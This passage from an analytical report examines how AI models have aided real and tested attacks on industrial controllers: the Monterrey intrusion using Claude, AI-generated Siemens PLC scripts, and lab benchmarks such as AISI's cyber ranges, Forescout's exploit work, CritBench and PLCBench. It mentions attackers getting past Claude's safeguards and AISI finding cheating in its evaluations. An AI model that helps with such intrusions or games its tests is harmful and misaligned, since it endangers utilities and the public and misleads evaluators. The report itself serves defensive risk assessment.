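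The accounts differ on how much of this Claude did on its own. Dragos writes that the model analysed the login page independently and carried out the attempts itself, while Help Net Security writes that the attackers instructed it to attack. Both could be true, since a person can approve a model's suggestion by typing one line. The number of prompts suggests that people directed the campaign throughout, so Claude was something between a chatbot and the kind of AI agent described earlier. According to SecurityWeek, Dragos said in May that AI carrying out industrial attacks by itself did not match what real attackers were doing.

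### How much did Claude add?

An engineer would have recognised the gateway at once, and a curious intruder could have looked up the product's name. But these intruders apparently came for data and might never have looked. Dragos notes that far more attackers can break into office networks than know anything about OT. If AI models routinely point those attackers to industrial equipment, attempts on it could increase even if no one becomes more skilled.

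I think this is the most important point about Monterrey, although that depends on what the attackers want. A thief after tax records has little reason to touch a pump, but an extortionist might have more, because it is worth paying to keep a city's water running.

Some of Dragos's other claims go further than its evidence. On the page introducing the full report, Dragos says the attackers had no meaningful knowledge of OT, but in the summary it says only that they did not demonstrate any. It also says in the summary that the AI tools helped develop a "viable access pathway" to the industrial systems. Every login attempt failed, so nobody knows whether the path was viable.

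Help Net Security argues that Claude's help in identifying the target was valuable, even though the attack itself was worthless. It says that a model that can recognise an industrial gateway and explain its significance supplies know-how whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. But recognising a gateway takes much less know-how than wrecking a refrigeration system. Claude worked out which login page mattered, which is a useful step in Assante and Lee's first stage, but the published accounts don't show it working out how changing a setting would affect the water. The article also says that the makers of ZionSiphon could not have identified such a target themselves, but they had already chosen their targets.

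If one of the passwords had worked, the attackers would have reached a web page that staff could use to control equipment. They might have been able to disrupt something immediately, as the attackers at the Norwegian dam did, or they might have found only readings, or controls whose effects they didn't understand. They could then have asked Claude to explain the screens, but the case gives no evidence of how good its explanations would have been.

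It is also hard to judge uplift from the time saved, because Dragos compares Claude's speed only with its own idea of how long such work normally takes. A skilled intruder would probably have used an existing toolkit for breaking into office networks instead of writing 17,000 lines from scratch. For an unskilled intruder, the time saved may have been much larger, since Claude also chose which technique to try next and repaired what didn't work. We don't know who the attackers were, so we can't tell which comparison is right.

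The password was enough to stop this attack even though the attacker used AI to write code quickly, but many of the controllers described earlier don't have a password.

### Later intrusions in Mexico and Ecuador

A similar campaign continued after the Monterrey attack. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026. The same campaign also affected government ministries, as well as municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Its servers were still active in June. Unit 42 discusses the campaign alongside Gambit's findings but doesn't clearly say that the same people attacked Monterrey. Unit 42 reports no access to OT.

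These attackers did not look especially capable. They repeatedly failed to copy a file of login details, and worked through a series of numbered scripts, each fixing a problem in an earlier one, until they found a workaround. They also left a chat interface for several AI models exposed on one of their own servers. Unit 42 thinks the models supplied the workarounds. If so, AI helped the attackers past a technical problem that might otherwise have stopped them, which is more interesting than saving a good programmer time.

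### AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens PLCs in the United States. The sectors they target most are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

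The attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed controllers that run outdated software or are poorly protected, some with default passwords or almost no login protection. The scripts can then read and write the controller's memory, settings and control program. The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and developing their abilities to cause physical disruption later.

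The advisory names no attacker or victim and reports no physical effect. It is also unclear about how far the attackers have gone. One passage says they are already reading and writing stored data, while another says they are using what they read to prepare for "future write operations" that would cause disruption. The writes so far may have been trials that changed nothing important, like the intruder in the tank example altering a number used only in a monthly report. The agencies don't say whether the attackers wrote to controllers at working plants or only to test equipment.

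The list of targeted models covers every model in several product families, so it may be weak evidence of what the attackers were looking for. It includes Siemens safety controllers, which would be alarming if the attackers had chosen them deliberately.

Some press coverage made the campaign sound further along than the advisory did. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes attackers hitting infrastructure at an "unprecedented scale" and AI systems that can chain exploits to take control of PLCs. The advisory makes neither claim. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, stays closer to the advisory, describing reconnaissance and capability development by unidentified attackers.

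### Does AI "dramatically" reduce the expertise needed?

The advisory's strongest claim is that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working scripts and malicious tools for industrial systems. The agencies give no measurement to support this and don't compare these attackers with others who worked without AI.

The programming was probably not very hard even before AI, because the scripts rely on a public software library that already handles communication with Siemens controllers. The weaknesses are also public, and the scanning services find the exposed devices. The attacker therefore only had to write a fairly modest program to connect these existing parts.

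A model that writes even a modest program may well make a dramatic difference to an attacker who can't program, but it would save a competent programmer perhaps some hours or days. So whether the claim is true or greatly exaggerated could depend on how well these attackers can program, which the advisory doesn't say.

The claim that AI saves attackers time is easier to believe. The agencies describe attackers revising their code rapidly and testing it against particular models of controller. AI could make it easier to adapt one script to several product families, or to produce a new version whenever defenders learn to recognise the old one. It could also help attackers disguise their code, since a model can write a convincing monitoring tool as easily as a malicious one. In the Monterrey case, the recovered files show that Claude revised its code about as quickly as the advisory suggests.

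However, the claim covers only writing scripts and tools, which may be a small part of the work of causing damage. For crude disruption, like the lockouts in Minnesota in July, the scripts probably matter less than the exposed controllers.

Accordingly, the agencies mostly recommend ordinary security practices, many of which also appear in the advisory on the Iran-affiliated campaign. They would presumably have recommended the same if a person had written every line.

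### AI-built malware at industrial firms

Most of the other AI-built malware used against industry has been for spying. Help Net Security highlights three groups besides the Monterrey attackers that used AI-built malware, out of roughly forty incidents in Kaspersky ICS CERT's quarterly review. None of the three is known to have reached a controller.

The first group, HeartlessSoul, spies on government agencies and on industrial and aviation companies. According to BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, the group disguised malware as software for registering Starlink terminals or training drone pilots. It used generative AI to write some of the scripts that installed the malware and to develop the main program, which collected email data and took screenshots. The group seems to be seeking geographical data and other information.

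The security company Positive Technologies found that a second group, GOFFEE, had attacked Russian defence companies using modules with "characteristics typical of LLM generation". The third group, Nimbus Manticore, is linked to Iran and sent fake job offers and meeting invitations to people in the software and aviation industries. In March 2026 it used a fake Zoom installer to plant a new program that gave it continuing access. Check Point, another security company, judged that the group had likely used AI to help develop the program.

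Spying can help attackers prepare for sabotage, as the theft of project files shows, but Kaspersky doesn't describe these groups as stealing information about industrial processes. The most physically destructive attack in the same review was on the Israeli food company's refrigeration system, and Kaspersky doesn't mention AI in its account of it. Those attackers understood the machinery and may not have needed an AI model, or they may have used one without anyone finding out.

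### How can anyone tell that AI wrote the code?

The evidence of AI use differs a great deal between these cases:

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Closest reported approach to machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Iran-linked accounts, 2024 | OpenAI's view of the conversations | Questions about controllers |
| Monterrey, 2026 | The attackers' recovered files and a count of their prompts | Failed logins at a gateway |
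| Campaign in Mexico and Ecuador, 2026 | Numbered scripts, repeated fixes and an exposed chat interface | None reported |
| Scripts for Siemens controllers, 2026 | Not explained | Reading and writing controller data |
| Three spying groups, 2026 | Mostly unexplained; features of the code in one case | None reported |

Attackers' conversations with a model are the best evidence, because they contain both the attackers' requests and the model's replies. An AI company can read them if the attackers used its service, but may not know who the attackers were. To connect the banned accounts with CyberAv3ngers, OpenAI had to rely on an outside source, which it called credible but did not name. Investigators can also find conversations on an attacker's server if the attacker is careless.

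Evidence from the code alone is much weaker. Unit 42 considers a series of numbered scripts with successive fixes consistent with the use of a language model, but people also write numbered scripts when something keeps failing. File names can be stronger evidence. In a separate campaign against Brazilian financial companies, the team found attack scripts with words like "creative" and "careful" in their names, as if someone had asked a model for several versions of the same thing, though a person could have chosen those names too.

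BI.ZONE says that HeartlessSoul developed its main malware with generative AI, but Kaspersky's summary of its own research on the group's malware doesn't mention AI. The analysts may disagree, emphasise different things or have looked at different samples. Attackers can also make AI-generated code harder to identify by rewriting it, removing its comments or mixing it with older code.

This matters most for the Siemens scripts, because the advisory states without qualification that AI generated them and gives no reasons. The agencies may have good evidence, such as the attackers' conversations or information from an AI company, and might not want to reveal how they got it. Their claim is some evidence in itself, but outsiders can't check it or tell whether AI wrote whole scripts or only parts of them.

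Proof that AI wrote the code would not show that it made a difference to the attack. Programmers of all kinds now use AI, so its traces will probably appear in more and more malware, including malware that its makers could easily have written without it. A rise in "AI-generated" attacks could therefore mean only that attackers have adopted AI, as other programmers have.

Attackers have probably also used AI in ways that nobody has detected. An attacker who asks a model to explain a stolen control program leaves no trace of the question on the controller. If the model runs on the attacker's own computer, no AI company has a record of it either. The change the attacker then makes may be very small, with no sign of who or what suggested it. AI help with understanding a plant is therefore harder for investigators to detect than help with coding, and it could also matter more.

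## Can AI systems reach and break into industrial controllers in tests?

AI systems can reach and break into industrial controllers in simulations, and one has done it on a real device with a lot of expert help. In May 2026, a model completed a simulated attack on an industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, without a person directing each step. In a separate experiment, researchers used AI to take control of a real PLC, but they had to keep correcting the AI, and a follow-up attempt ruined the device. In tests like these, unlike in real attacks, researchers can record everything the model does. But most tests skip some of the work a real attacker would have to do first.

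### A simulated attack on an industrial network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has several, including "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's office network, and "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack. In each range, an AI agent must find and exploit one weakness after another to move between computers until it reaches a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment.

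In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it got stuck in the IT sections, so its failure doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking OT, which it may never have had the chance to try.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this was the first time any model had completed it. The result matters because Claude had not got as far at Monterrey, where, according to Help Net Security, it found the industrial gateway but failed to log in.

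AISI did not say in its May post whether the three successful runs followed the industrial steps as designed. A model that found an unplanned shortcut might have reached the goal without understanding much about control systems. This concern is reasonable because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the model's reliability. With three successes, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

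AISI's later findings appear in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July report on its tests of the model. No other model had completed Cooling Tower by then.

| Model | The Last Ones (office network) | Cooling Tower (industrial) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos 5 | Similar to Opus 5 | Not completed |
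| Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | Not completed; at best 3 of 5 progress markers |

Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the office network and worse on the industrial one. Skill at attacking office networks may carry over only partly to industrial ones, but the difference could also be chance. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent would fail ten attempts in a row about one time in five. AISI draws "no strong conclusion" about what Opus 5 can do against operational technology (OT).

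### How realistic is the range?

The agent in an AISI range starts inside the network with a set objective, so it doesn't have to choose a target or break in from outside. The networks are small, and AISI deliberately includes common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. There are no active defenders. The range records actions that security software would detect, but detection has no consequences for the agent.

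These gaps make the ranges a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended refinery. The gaps matter less when judging attacks on small utilities, which often lack monitoring. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended office networks once it has access.

AISI has also built a range called "Doing Life", which resembles The Last Ones but adds some basic defences, including antivirus software on every computer. No model had completed it by July, although Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. The defences seem to help, but models may soon overcome them.

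An attacker can also try again. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run on an AISI range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so money would be a small obstacle. But on a real network, each failed attempt gives the owner another chance to notice, and the attempts would not be independent if the owner reacted to the first one.

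Models are quickly getting better at the kind of general hacking that stopped Mythos Preview in April. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, based on how long a human expert would need for each task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The tasks cover skills like analysing software and attacking websites, so the trend is better evidence of how soon an agent might get through the office network than of what it could do in the plant.

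### Adapting an exploit to a real controller

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a system to make it do something it shouldn't. In 2026 Forescout, a security company, tested whether AI could adapt an exploit from one PLC to another. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one model made by WAGO. They gave Claude this exploit, the built-in software of a similar WAGO model, and a real PLC of the second model to test on.

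The researchers did not have the original source code and could not see what was happening inside the PLC when an attempt failed. Most demonstrations of AI hacking involve ordinary software, where the model gets much more feedback.

Early on, Claude crashed the PLC and found what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw. But a crash does not give an attacker control, and the first attempts to gain control failed. In one session, Claude misunderstood the PLC's software and produced an exploit that did not work. The researchers switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and pointed it to the relevant part of the software. Claude still spent a lot of time on false leads.

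The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Neither figure includes the earlier stages or the cost of the researchers' time. Cybersecurity Dive reports eight hours as the total, which understates the effort.

Once the exploit worked, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two small programs that ran on the PLC and sent harmless network messages. Solving one problem specific to that device had taken much longer.

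The researchers then tried to extend the exploit into a program for controlling the PLC remotely, but Claude permanently disabled the device during these tests. That would be a serious failure for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, because it would end their access and give staff a disabled controller to investigate. It might not matter to someone who only wanted to stop the process, and the attackers in Poland ruined control devices on purpose.

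### Did Claude help Forescout's researchers?

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without ruining the PLC. AI may have been no help to that researcher, or even a hindrance. A novice would probably have failed, because someone had to notice dead ends and tell Claude where to look. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed help "to focus on what to exploit and how".

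The people who would gain most are probably in between, such as a programmer who can analyse software but has never worked on a PLC. We can't tell from the experiment how much they would gain, because Forescout did not compare people working with and without AI.

The result may also be out of date. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to turn one of a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit, roughly the step that Claude had so much trouble with on the PLC. Opus 4.8, which is newer than the model Forescout used, succeeded in 22 of 250 trials, while Opus 5 succeeded in 131 and Mythos 5 in 221. The test leaves out some of the browser's normal protections, and far more information is public about Firefox than about a PLC's built-in software, so the improvement may not carry over fully to PLCs, though it would be surprising if none of it did.

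The cost per device could also fall quickly, because an exploit for one model of PLC should work on other units running the same software. An attacker might then spread the $536 cost over many targets. Forescout's main worry about the future is this reuse of exploits.

For now, attackers don't need an exploit for many exposed controllers. Exploits matter more if the owner has set a good password, or if the attacker wants deeper control than the manufacturer's features allow. In earlier research, Forescout used the original flaw in a scenario where an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge. That took substantial expertise, and Forescout advised most owners at the time not to make such attacks a high priority. It now thinks they should reconsider because of AI.

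### Can models work with substation equipment?

Getting onto a device is of little use to an attacker who can't communicate with it properly. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CritBench*, tested this skill on digital substations, where the relays and breakers of a power grid exchange messages over a network. They gave five language models 81 tasks of three kinds:

- 30 tasks used configuration files from real equipment. The model might have to count the protective functions or spot an unauthorised change.
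- 30 tasks used recordings of network traffic, for instance to work out which device had sent a message.
- 21 tasks used a live software imitation of a substation device. The model might have to open a simulated breaker or change a protection setting.

GPT-5.1 did best, getting 86.4 percent of tasks correct across all runs, while GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, got 43.3 percent. The models generally did well at reading files. GPT-5.1 scored 95.7 percent on file-reading tasks without any special help, which suggests that models can already interpret much of how engineers describe a substation. This ability matters because attackers have been stealing such files.

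The live tasks were harder. Agents often tried to change values that the device only reports, instead of the ones that control it. In the tank example, this would mean trying to lower the water by editing the level reading. Some agents also got stuck repeating the same steps when the device gave an unfamiliar reply or none at all.

The researchers then gave the models a set of tools that handled the details of the industrial protocols, the rules that devices follow when they exchange messages. This made a large difference to the live tasks:

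| Model | Live tasks, no special tools | Live tasks, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |

The paper says agents consistently failed at targeted changes to a device, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 98.1 percent. This may be true mainly of weaker models and runs without the tools. The paper's text and table also give slightly different figures for the tools' average benefit. But the tools clearly helped every model with the live tasks, so the main obstacle for the better models seems to have been the mechanics of communicating with the device. Someone has to write such tools, but only once, as with the packaged attacks Langner warned about.

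CritBench told the agent where the device was and, in the live tasks, that it could read and write values there, so it doesn't test whether an agent could reach a substation. Success meant changing a value inside a software imitation with no physical process attached. PLCBench was designed to test effects on a physical process. Keppler and colleagues also warn that their imitation can't replace research on the manufacturers' own software.

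A typical GPT-5.1 run lasted 25 seconds and cost three cents. The tested models are much weaker than the strongest ones available by late 2026, so the scores probably understate what a current model could do.

### Code for the wrong manufacturer

AI-written code can look convincing but not work on its target. A program that communicates with a PLC usually relies on a library, which is ready-made code for a particular protocol, and some protocols work only with one manufacturer's equipment. *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (Rashid, Hira and Rath, 2026) measures how often language models choose a library for the wrong manufacturer.

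A study examined 883 attack scripts from earlier work by Cook and colleagues, who had asked five models to write code for controllers from three manufacturers. Its checker compared the libraries in each script with a table of the equipment each library supports, without running any of the scripts.

The checker found a mismatch in 180 of the 883 scripts, or 20.4 percent. Some scripts named more than one manufacturer, so their target was unclear. With those excluded, and counting only scripts that used the wrong library to communicate, the figure was 118 of 833, or 14.2 percent. The libraries were nearly always real, so a check for invented ones would have missed almost all of these errors.

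The true rate could be lower, because the researchers took each script's target from its file name. For 318 scripts, they could also identify the manufacturer from the code. Of these scripts, 23.9 percent had the wrong library when judged by file name, but only 11.6 percent did when judged by the code. Either the models often wrote consistent code for a manufacturer other than the one requested, or some file names are misleading. The overall error rate could also be much higher, since the checker can identify only 7 of 24 common libraries and tests for only one kind of mistake.

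It is also unclear whether people do better. None of the 28 human-written files that the researchers could check had a mismatch, but that is too few for a comparison, and most of the human-written collection was library and test code rather than attack scripts.

This kind of mistake is probably a minor obstacle for attackers. A script for the wrong manufacturer would usually fail to connect, and an agent could read the error and try a different library. Someone using a chatbot could paste the error back in. A script that connects but changes the wrong value is much harder to recover from, because there may be no sign that anything went wrong.

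Rashid and colleagues also found a problem with software meant to detect AI-written code. A simple detector separated the AI scripts from the human ones perfectly, but checking for a line break at the end of each file worked almost as well. About 95 percent of the human-written files had one, and none of the AI-written files did. The detector could have been relying on differences in where the files came from rather than on signs of AI authorship. Investigators who attribute malware to AI from its code alone could make the same mistake.

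### GPT-6 Astra and other later models

The public evidence on newer models is mostly about general hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Its average success rate on long, multi-stage attacks was 59 percent, compared with 27 percent for Sol.

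Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, whose owners have removed as many weaknesses as they can. Irregular gives no separate result for OT.

OpenAI nevertheless rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get this rating. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualifies if it can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Irregular's finding seems to conflict with this rating, but OpenAI may have had stronger results from other tests, or the two companies may define "hardened" differently.

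No post title in AISI's list up to late October 2026 mentions an industrial result for Claude Opus 5.5 or Astra. Such results may still exist, since AISI's findings on Opus 5 appeared in Anthropic's system card rather than under their own title. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released, but the tests named in its summary involved exploiting ordinary software.

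Astra would probably do better than Opus 4.6 on a task like Forescout's, because that task required the same general skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Improvement on Cooling Tower is less certain, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both did worse there than the earlier Mythos Preview.

### How developers restrict these capabilities

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its new models might assist with industrial intrusions aimed at real-world effects, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). It planned to rely on access controls, monitoring and stronger protection for its own systems. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it added stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model and monitoring of tool use for Astra. Isolation and encryption make the model harder to steal, while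 monitoring is meant to catch misuse.

Developers also vary what a model will agree to do for different customers. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber under a trusted-access scheme and trained it mainly to refuse fewer security requests, not to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Customers outside such a scheme may therefore have a model with nearly the same skills, so the protection depends on how well the refusals and monitoring work.

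Anthropic uses separate software to check requests to Claude and block harmful ones. It lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers fix their own products, but not in compiled software, the form in which a finished product runs. This restriction is especially relevant to industrial controllers because outsiders rarely have their source code. It would probably have obstructed part of Forescout's experiment, and it could also obstruct plant owners who want to test their own equipment.

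Outside testers have had little success against these blocks. One company spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed one of the example tasks, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another spent around 16 hours and completed none. However, Anthropic's list of categories for its own internal tests includes ransomware and data theft but not industrial systems.

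The kind of code that attackers have used against PLCs so far may be harder to block, because engineers write scripts to read and change controller data every day. The scripts described in the August advisory on Siemens controllers imitated legitimate monitoring tools. An AI developer would lose many honest customers if it blocked all such requests, but allowing them would help some attackers. The Monterrey attackers got past Claude's safeguards even for more obviously suspicious work.

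None of these controls works on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer can't monitor or withdraw it, and users can often train it to stop refusing. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models it had tested trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. One of them, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, the model that produced Forescout's exploit. On the longer ranges, it was closer to the older Opus 4.5.

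If that gap held, an open-weight model could match the April version of Mythos Preview by about the end of 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump in capability. A later assessment with its American counterpart found that another open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading US systems. But plant owners probably have only months before attackers can use models this capable without a developer monitoring them.

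## Can AI systems turn access to a controller into a physical effect?

AI systems have done this in the laboratory, but only with simulated processes, and only one of the five models tested succeeded in more than a third of its runs. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that AI agents working through real programmable logic controllers (PLCs) pushed simulated processes into a chosen abnormal state and held them there in 75 of 240 runs. GPT 5.5 produced half of these successes. The agents had no map of the controllers they were attacking, which weakens the idea that an attacker must know a plant's controls in advance. But the researchers gave the agents access to the PLC and told them what state to aim for. The tests also had no operator watching and no real machinery that could be damaged.

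### How PLCBench works

PLCBench is a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real controllers run a simulated physical process. It used four commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Ten times a second, a computer simulating the process sent the PLC new sensor readings and collected its commands to the pumps, valves or heaters.

Each PLC ran four processes in turn:

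- a single tank with a controlled water level
- a heater with a controlled temperature
- a vessel in which the level and the temperature affect each other
- four connected tanks fed by two pumps.

The agent had a goal for each process, such as keeping the single tank too full. The four-tank goal was the most awkward because the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another within a middle range.

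The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, the goal and a tool that showed limited live readings. It did not receive the control program, a list of what each stored value did, or the name of the PLC's protocol. In the tank example from the start of this report, the agent would be told to overfill the tank, but not which of several hundred stored values was the set point. It could write and run its own programs, and was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

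A separate evaluator, which used no language model, scored each run from recordings of the network traffic and the simulated process, not from the agent's own account of what it had achieved. Beforehand, the researchers ran each of the 16 pairings of PLC and process for an hour without interference to make sure that it stayed stable, so a success can't be explained by the process drifting on its own. They then used a script given the answers to confirm that the goal was reachable in every pairing.

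### From 240 runs to 75

Five models attempted each of the 16 pairings three times, which makes 240 runs. The evaluator recorded how far each one got.

| Stage | Runs | Share of runs from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 240 | |
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 79.6% |
| Read data from it | 142 | 74.3% |
| Wrote data to it | 141 | 99.3% |
| Changed something linked to the process | 137 | 97.2% |
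| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 83.9% |
| Sustained the goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 65.2% |

Multiplying the shares gives the overall success rate:

0.796 × 0.743 × 0.993 × 0.972 × 0.839 × 0.652 ≈ 0.31

This resembles the layer of protection calculation for the pressure vessel, but it doesn't require the stages to be independent. Each share counts only the runs that passed the previous stage, so the product of the shares must equal 75 out of 240, or 31.3 percent.

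In 98 of the failed runs the agent never read any data, and in 62 it changed something relevant but could not sustain the goal. Only five runs failed in between. Once an agent could read from a PLC, it could nearly always write to it, because the researchers had deliberately left the PLCs writable. If an owner blocked unauthorised writes, the 99.3 percent success rate for writing could fall close to zero, and so could the share of runs that achieved the goal.

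If every run had managed to read data and the later shares had stayed the same, roughly 53 percent of runs would have succeeded. The researchers tried something close to this by replacing the four PLCs with a software version that had one common interface. All 60 of those runs changed something relevant, and 30 (50 percent) sustained the goal.

### Talking to an unfamiliar controller

Of the 98 early failures, 96 were on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. The agents read data from the Siemens and Schneider controllers in 118 of 120 runs. They found the Beckhoff controller's service in all 60 runs but read data in only 12. They found the Mitsubishi controller's service in only 12 of 60 runs, and read data in all 12. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read data from either the Beckhoff or the Mitsubishi controller.

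The test can't show whether some manufacturers' products are safer than others, because each interface appeared on only one device. Differences in the results could come from the protocol, the way a connection has to be set up or the quality of the public software for making one. The agents failed because they couldn't work out how to connect, not because the PLCs blocked them, and Zhou and colleagues expect this difficulty to disappear over time.

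Somebody probably has to solve the problem of communicating with a controller only once. When Keppler and colleagues gave models ready-made tools for communicating with a simulated substation device, every model improved. The software PLC in PLCBench had a similar effect. A better connection tool doesn't reveal a password, so passwords are a different kind of obstacle.

### Holding a process in the wrong state

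The second group of failures has more to do with the physical process. The next table covers the 137 runs in which the agent changed something relevant.

| Process | Runs with a relevant change | Goal sustained |
|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 34 | 25 (74%) |
| Heater | 36 | 20 (56%) |
| Level and temperature together | 34 | 19 (56%) |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 11 (33%) |

With the heater and the combined vessel, the agents could nearly always disturb the process, but the control program often corrected the disturbance within 30 seconds. With the four tanks, many agents never disturbed the process. In one run, GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value by its eighth action but didn't disturb the tanks until its 46th or complete the goal until its 48th. In another, Sonnet 5 made a relevant change by its 16th action but didn't cause even the five-second disturbance in its remaining 84 actions.

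The researchers call the final stage "sustained physical impact", but in all four processes the goal began just short of the main limit at which the control program's emergency logic would activate. For the single tank, this is like holding the water unusually high but still below the float switch, which may do no harm. In this report's terms, a success in PLCBench is a disruption. Whether it would cause damage or injury depends on what a real vessel contained and how much safety margin its designers had left.

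The emergency logic guarded against extreme values of single measurements but not against dangerous combinations of measurements. In the combined vessel, for example, a high level made the program start draining but did not make it turn off the heater. Zhou and colleagues reasonably suggest that plants should also protect against such combinations, and should keep the most important protections off the controller that an attacker can write to. The tests included no independent safety system or relief valve, which can keep a compromised controller from injuring someone.

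### How much did the models differ?

The average of 31.3 percent hides a very large spread.

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Pairings with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairings with three successes out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 (79%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 3 | 0 |

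An attacker would presumably choose the best model available, so the best model's 79 percent is more informative than the average. GPT 5.5 was better at both of the difficult steps. It was the only model to reach the goal on the Beckhoff controller, and it succeeded in 38 of the 40 runs in which it made a relevant change. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 97 such runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro disturbed the process in 20 of its 23 such runs but kept control for long enough in only five.

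Even GPT 5.5 wasn't dependable. It succeeded on all three attempts in only nine of the 16 pairings. In the laboratory, a failed run didn't hinder the next one, because the researchers reset the PLC and the process in between. A real plant would stay in whatever state the failed attempt left it, and its staff might start looking for the cause.

The scores may not reflect ability alone, because outright refusals counted as failures. A model with stricter safeguards could therefore score lower than a less capable one. GPT 5.5 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model by the time the paper appeared, and the researchers used its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help draft the text.

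### Does more information about the process help?

The researchers repeated 90 of the runs, this time letting the agents see intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and a summary of recent changes. The agents still had no map of the PLC's stored values. These runs used the Siemens and Schneider controllers, which were easy to connect to, and left out the single tank.

| | Limited view | Fuller view |
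|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 |
| Changed something relevant | 86 | 89 |
| Disturbed the process | 69 | 78 |
| Sustained the goal | 38 | 57 |
| Success after a relevant change | 44.2% | 64.0% |

The fuller view made almost no difference to how many agents changed something relevant, but among those that did, it raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. With 90 runs in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the runs involve only five models and three processes, so the gap could be quite different with other models or processes.

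This lends some support to concerns about attackers who collect alarm data and configuration files, as Dragos says VOLTZITE does. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents received live measurements rather than stolen documents, but both can help an attacker understand how the process is responding or is likely to respond.

Plants can't easily hide this information, because operators need it. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a person or program allowed to see detailed measurements should not automatically be allowed to change anything. The one-way links described earlier enforce this separation for data that leaves the plant. The researchers did not test any of their proposed defences.

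### Is process knowledge still a barrier?

Help Net Security argued that attackers are held back by a lack of know-how that takes years in an industry to acquire. PLCBench seriously challenges part of that argument. GPT 5.5 had no experience of these particular systems and no documents about their controls, yet it reached the goal at least once in every pairing, including the four tanks. Its successful runs typically took about 38 actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that capable agents can now learn through experiment some of what an attacker once had to know beforehand.

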